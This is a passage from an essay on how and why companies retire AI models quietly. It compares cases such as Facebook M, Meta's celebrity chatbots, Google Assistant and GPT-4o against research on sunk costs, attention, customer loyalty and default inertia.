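Real companies seem to show a modest version of the effect. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) examines mergers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, so stock market movements between signing and closing change the price by chance. Buyers who happened to pay more were less likely to sell the business later. Paying a fairly high price rather than a fairly low one reduced later sales by 8 to 9 percent, so about 92 buyers sold where 100 otherwise would have. The effect was concentrated in the years when the chief executive who made the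 purchase was still in office.

An effect of that size could keep an assistant running for a few more years, but it can't explain why Amazon kept funding a devices business that lost more than $25 billion. Jassy was also willing to write off other devices from the Bezos years.

Simester and Zhang (2010), in *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?*, explain how a company can keep a bad product going without anyone making a mistake. If the company rewards managers for successful products, they have a reason to continue even when they know demand will be low. It could also pay them to end bad products, but managers who are paid either way have less reason to work for a success. Alexa's managers had a similar incentive, since they could claim credit for part of what Echo owners spent on Prime. Simester and Zhang's argument is theoretical, so it shows that continuing a bad product can make sense,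 but not how common this is.

### Attention at the launch and at the end

Quiet endings might instead be common because launches draw attention and endings don't. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared information using up attention to rabbits eating up lettuce (Conversable Economist, 2015). Hapgood (2018) credits Simon with moving the discussion from how much information there is to how people divide their attention.

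A company can hire a hall and invite reporters for a launch, but it has no reason to do so for a closure. If few people notice, ending a product does the company little harm. Simon was making an argument, though, and did not measure how much less attention closures get.

Financial economists have tried to measure something similar. In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2008) examined 143,583 announcements of company profits from 1995 to 2006. They suspected that investors pay less attention on Fridays because the weekend is coming. To test this, they compared each company's profit with analysts' forecasts and measured how far its share price moved after good and bad surprises.

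| | Friday announcements compared with other weekdays |
|---|---|
| Immediate movement in the share price | 15 percent smaller |
| Delayed movement over the following weeks | 70 percent larger |
| Extra trading around the announcement | 8 percent lower |

The delay matters for the comparison with assistants. Investors missed some of Friday's news at first but caught up later, so the total effect on the price was about the same. A manager who cared only about the next few days would gain by announcing bad news on a Friday, and some managers seem to have believed this. *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, an earlier version of the study, found that earnings announced on Fridays were 45 percent more likely to fall short of forecasts.

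In *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, Vedrashko (2016) describes a serious objection that he, Roni Michaely and Amir Rubin raised. Companies that sometimes announce on Fridays get a weaker response on every day of the week. When the three compared those companies' Friday announcements with the same companies' announcements on other days, the difference disappeared. They conclude that something about the companies, rather than distracted investors, produced the original result. Simmons (2014) describes a working paper in which the accounting researcher Ed deHaan and others also found that burying profit news on a Friday doesn't work.

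Drug warnings are a closer comparison for a product's ending, because their audience is the public rather than professional investors. *Release Bad News on a Friday* (Marginal Revolution, 2019) describes a study which found that safety alerts issued on Fridays appeared in 23 to 66 percent fewer news articles than alerts on other days, and that people shared them 34 percent less on social media. Regulators choose the day, so the Friday alerts may also have differed in other ways.

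Six of the endings in the table have an exact date. Facebook announced M's closure on a Monday, and Humane announced the AI Pin's on a Tuesday. OpenAI removed GPT-4o on a Thursday in 2025 and announced its second retirement on another Thursday. Microsoft announced the end of Cortana on Windows on a Friday, and Google announced on a Friday that it would replace Assistant on phones. Two Fridays out of six is more than one would expect, but companies choosing weekdays at random would pick Friday at least twice about a third of the time. Google can't have gained much by choosing a Friday, since Assistant's users then had 18 months to hear the news.

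### M and the celebrity chatbots

M and the celebrity chatbots are the best cases in the table for examining whether an assistant's shutdown goes unnoticed, because neither had a large following to draw attention to it.

Facebook announced M in August 2015. Software answered requests that people typed in Messenger, and contractors checked its work. Social Media Today writes that Facebook originally wanted M to do everything, including negotiating better rates on people's utility bills. M could book tickets, buy things and draw pictures, and it once sent parrots to a news organization. Each of these jobs took human labor, and Facebook never expanded M beyond about 2,000 people in California. On January 8, 2018, Facebook told those users that the service would end on January 19, according to The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018).

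At least eight news sites covered the closure of M, which about 2,000 people could use. Quartz, Neowin (*Facebook M, the company's smart assistant, is retiring*) and ITPro (*Facebook bins M, its AI-powered virtual assistant*) all drew on reporting by The Verge. iMore titled its story *R.I.P., personal assistant you probably never heard of*.

Meta's celebrity chatbots had a much grander start. They had the faces of people such as Tom Brady and Paris Hilton but played invented characters. The one with Snoop Dogg's face was a "Dungeon Master" who helped plan role-playing games. Sternlicht (2023) called the chatbots one of the flashiest announcements at Meta's developer conference in September 2023. When she tested them a week later, they often ignored, and sometimes criticized, products that the real celebrities advertised. That November, Fortune (2023) reported that parents and therapists feared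 children wouldn't understand that a familiar face belonged to a made-up character.

Ten months after the launch, the chatbots' Facebook and Instagram pages went offline, apparently without advance notice from Meta. According to Android Authority, The Information noticed, and Meta confirmed to the outlet that it had discontinued the feature. Siegler's *RIP Meta's Celebrity AI Chatbots* quotes The Information's finding that none of them had gathered a particularly big following. Futurism called them "the weirdest chatbots to ever do it", while Social Media Today doubted that the launch had created much excitement either.

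Journalists therefore noticed both endings, but readers do not seem to have done anything about them. The attention explanation does not distinguish endings that reporters miss from endings that users accept. Users accepted M's ending. A product with 2,000 users can close without protest, even when the press is watching closely, because hardly anyone has lost it.

The launches probably got more coverage than the closures, since BuzzFeed News later described M's debut as astonishing and the celebrity chatbots were presented on stage at a conference. But nobody seems to have counted the articles. Someone with access to a newspaper archive could spend an afternoon counting those published about each product in the week after its launch and the week after its closure, then compare both totals with its number of users.

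The endings did little harm to Meta's reputation. Meta paid millions for the celebrities' likenesses and, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year*, cut short contracts that were supposed to run for more than two years. But closing M did not stop people from trying the company's later assistants. Meta now offers Muse, an agent that buys things for users, which is much of what M did with human help.

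### A few devoted users

A small group of users who care a great deal about an assistant can cause more trouble when it ends than a large group who don't. *A Customer Perspective on Product Eliminations*, a marketing study by Homburg, Fürst and Prigge (2009), found that ending a product can impose severe economic and psychological costs on customers and seriously reduce their satisfaction and loyalty. These costs depended partly on how the company behaved while withdrawing the product.

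The #keep4o campaign fits that finding. Wu sorted the campaign's posts by main subject and found 8,548 about people's experiences with GPT-4o, 8,787 about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, and 6,262 (11 percent) about organizing the campaign. Much of the anger was about OpenAI's conduct, which the company could have improved at little cost.

But customers who care about a product are not necessarily the ones who leave. *Enhancing customer retention in case of service elimination?* (Stiassny, Somosi and Kolos, 2019) used records of 10,065 customers of a Hungarian telephone company from the three months before and after it ended some service packages. Customers were more likely to stay if their price fell, if they had been with the company longer, and if they had more contact with it. In the published version, *Customer defection due to service elimination and post-elimination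 customer behavior*, Somosi, Stiassny and colleagues (2021) found that a price rise was less likely to drive away long-standing customers, heavy users and older customers. They advise companies to concentrate on keeping new customers and light users.

If ChatGPT's customers behave like the Hungarian phone customers, the people most upset about GPT-4o were also the least likely to cancel. Their protest would then put little pressure on OpenAI, which could wait for it to pass. But the comparison is doubtful, because a replacement phone package provides the same calls as the old one, and people don't name their phone packages or confide in them. OpenAI has not said how many subscribers canceled in February 2026.

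The table gives little support to the idea that a small group of attached users can stop a company from retiring an assistant. OpenAI gave way in August 2025, when most of its users had just lost GPT-4o, but not the following February, when few people were still choosing it. Lai's study covers only the August protest, when the users affected were a large group, so it shouldn't be used to predict what a small group can achieve.

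Small groups have done better at getting help when an assistant ends than at preventing the ending. Moxie's owners got software that kept their robots talking. Google's critics got faster responses from Gemini, but Google did not bring back Assistant. Under pressure from the attorneys general, Character.AI agreed to leave minors' accounts out of its sale, though the buyer probably did not want those accounts after the lawsuits.

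The people who ask for such help can also make an ending more expensive. *Addressing a product management's orphan* (2018), a study of suppliers with business customers, describes how ending a product saves money but harms customer relationships, and how trying to reduce that harm makes the choice even harder. Humane, for example, would have had to spend part of HP's $116 million on refunds that the law did not clearly require.

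### Making room for a successor

Perhaps large companies instead end an assistant to replace it with a newer one, and would do so whether or not the public was watching.

The table supports this less strongly than it first appears to. Facebook, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google all named a successor to what they withdrew, while Humane, which had nothing else to offer, did not. But a company with many products can nearly always name one of them as the successor, so it is more useful to ask whether the new product needed to take the old one's place.

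Gemini clearly needed Google Assistant gone, because only one assistant on a phone can answer to "Hey Google", and Gemini couldn't reach anyone who still used Assistant. GPT-5 needed to replace GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, but GPT-4o didn't have to be removed, since both were available in the menu for six months. The original M had even less need to make room for a successor. Huddleston (2017), in *Facebook Debuts New Suggestions for its Messenger AI Assistant*, reports that M's automated suggestions had been running since April 2017. They appeared in ordinary Messenger conversations, while the original M had its own chat, so the two could run together.

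Cortana is the weakest example of an assistant ended by its successor, because Microsoft had taken it off the Windows 11 taskbar more than a year before the company had a chatbot to promote. Meta replaced its celebrity chatbots with AI Studio, which lets people make their own characters, but it could easily have kept Tom Brady's character there. In these cases the successor was probably a justification for the ending more than its cause. Saving money is a simpler reason, particularly for M, which relied on contractors.

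An assistant can still end more quietly if it has a successor, especially when the company controls the default. The best evidence comes from search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 Americans and recorded their desktop web searches for about two months. Nearly all of them used Google.

The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users chose Microsoft's Bing. The researchers offered another group $10 to use Bing for two days, and 81 percent accepted. After the two days, these people got no further instructions and were free to go back to Google.

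| Time since the change | Still using Bing |
|---|---|
| One week | 66 percent |
| Two weeks | 60 percent |
| Two months | 46 percent |

Hardly anyone chose Bing, but nearly half of those who had been moved to it stayed. Of those who stayed, 38 percent said they preferred Bing, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. So roughly one in five of the people who accepted the $10 kept Bing through inertia. In the study's model, an estimated 34 percent of users pay persistently little attention to their choice of search engine.

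Google's experience with Gemini looks similar. Only a small share of Assistant's users switched in the first year, when switching was optional. The experiment suggests that if Google had then made Gemini everyone's default but let people switch back, a large share would have stayed with Gemini, many without having formed an opinion. Google changed the default without letting people switch back, which removed the easiest way to find out how many disliked the change.

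The experiment doesn't show how many people would have returned to Assistant. Bing and Google work in nearly the same way, whereas an assistant stores the names of a household's lamps, and a family notices at once if the kitchen light doesn't turn off. Participants were also better educated than the average American and had agreed to switch for money. The researchers warn that switching could be harder on phones. Some people did care which search engine they used, since about a quarter of the Google users stayed with Google even when offered $25 to try Bing for two weeks. But that preference is milder than the attachment behind the protests over GPT-4o.

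Whether an assistant ends quietly seems to depend on both defaults and attention. A company whose assistant is the default can move users to a new one without asking them, and they have little reason to notice as long as the new assistant does most of what the old one did. GPT-4o was also a default, but its removal was not quiet. Many ChatGPT users noticed on the first day that the answers had changed.

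### Endings nobody recorded

All of these comparisons miss the quietest endings, because an assistant is in the table only if someone wrote about how it ended. Adding more examples of the same kind wouldn't fix this. M had 2,000 users and is in the table because it belonged to Facebook. If a startup with 2,000 users had closed the same service in the same week, it would probably have left only a farewell page, at a web address that expired a year later.

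Suppose that 100 assistants close in a year. Ten have devoted users who protest, and reporters cover nine of those closures. The other 90 close without protest, and reporters cover nine of those too. Anyone who studies only the 18 closures in the news would conclude that half of all closures lead to protest, when the true figure is one in ten.

The flaw affects the attention explanation most, since the closures that would best support it are missing. It also makes the companies look better. Firms that gave notice are easier to find than firms that gave none, so the notice periods in the table are probably longer than is typical. Rescues like Moxie's are probably overrepresented too, because they made a good story.

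Some assistants ended quietly as part of a larger shutdown that people remember. In June 2023, Google closed the voice apps that outside companies had built for Assistant. Each app was a small assistant with an owner and perhaps some regular users, but few of the individual closures were probably reported.

Researchers could avoid most of the problem by choosing which assistants to study before any of them close. They could list every assistant on sale in an app store on a particular day, then record two years later which were still running, how much warning the others had given, and whether anyone had complained. S&P did something like this when it followed its 14 front-runners in generative AI, but it chose companies that were already famous and tracked their valuations. A list of unknown apps would be much more useful because it would include the assistants that closed without anybody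 noticing.
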